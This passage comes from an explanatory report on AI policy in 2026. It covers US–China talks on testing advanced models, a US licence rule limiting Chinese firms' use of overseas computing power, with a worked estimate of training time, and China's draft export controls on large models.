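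Each country could instead have its own institute test domestic models by a common method and share the results. Amodei says compulsory testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The dialogue gives them a place to discuss common tests but does not oblige either to stop a release.

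Without an agreement, a government can pressure a foreign developer through the developer's customers, the websites that host its files or the chips it needs. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder to find, but copies would remain on other sites. Conditions on chip access would matter more to the developer because they affect its next model, though it could avoid them by using domestic chips.

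### The position in December 2026

The latest major US restriction concerns computing power. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced American chips abroad without importing them. 虎嗅's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard disks, because their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Other companies later did the same work over the internet. By one estimate, Chinese firms could use the equivalent of about a million H100 processors abroad.

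A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre outside China supplies a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 H100s, with a grace period until around February 2027. For comparison, Ai2 used 1,024 H100s for 56 days to train its first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model. On 750, the same work would take

56 × 1,024 ÷ 750 ≈ 76 days.

The limit therefore still allows useful research models but makes it much harder to train a model like Kimi K3 abroad. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million lease of newer Nvidia processors in Indonesia. DeepSeek is better placed because it trains in China and has adapted its models to Huawei's chips. The rule does not affect weights already in circulation. It also restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones, so users everywhere may get fewer good open models of both kinds.

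In China, the comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CCTV-linked account assured companies they could continue business as usual. Until the final list takes effect, laboratories must register the exports it covers. After that, a Chinese laboratory's freedom to publish its largest models will depend on whether the ministry keeps approval automatic.
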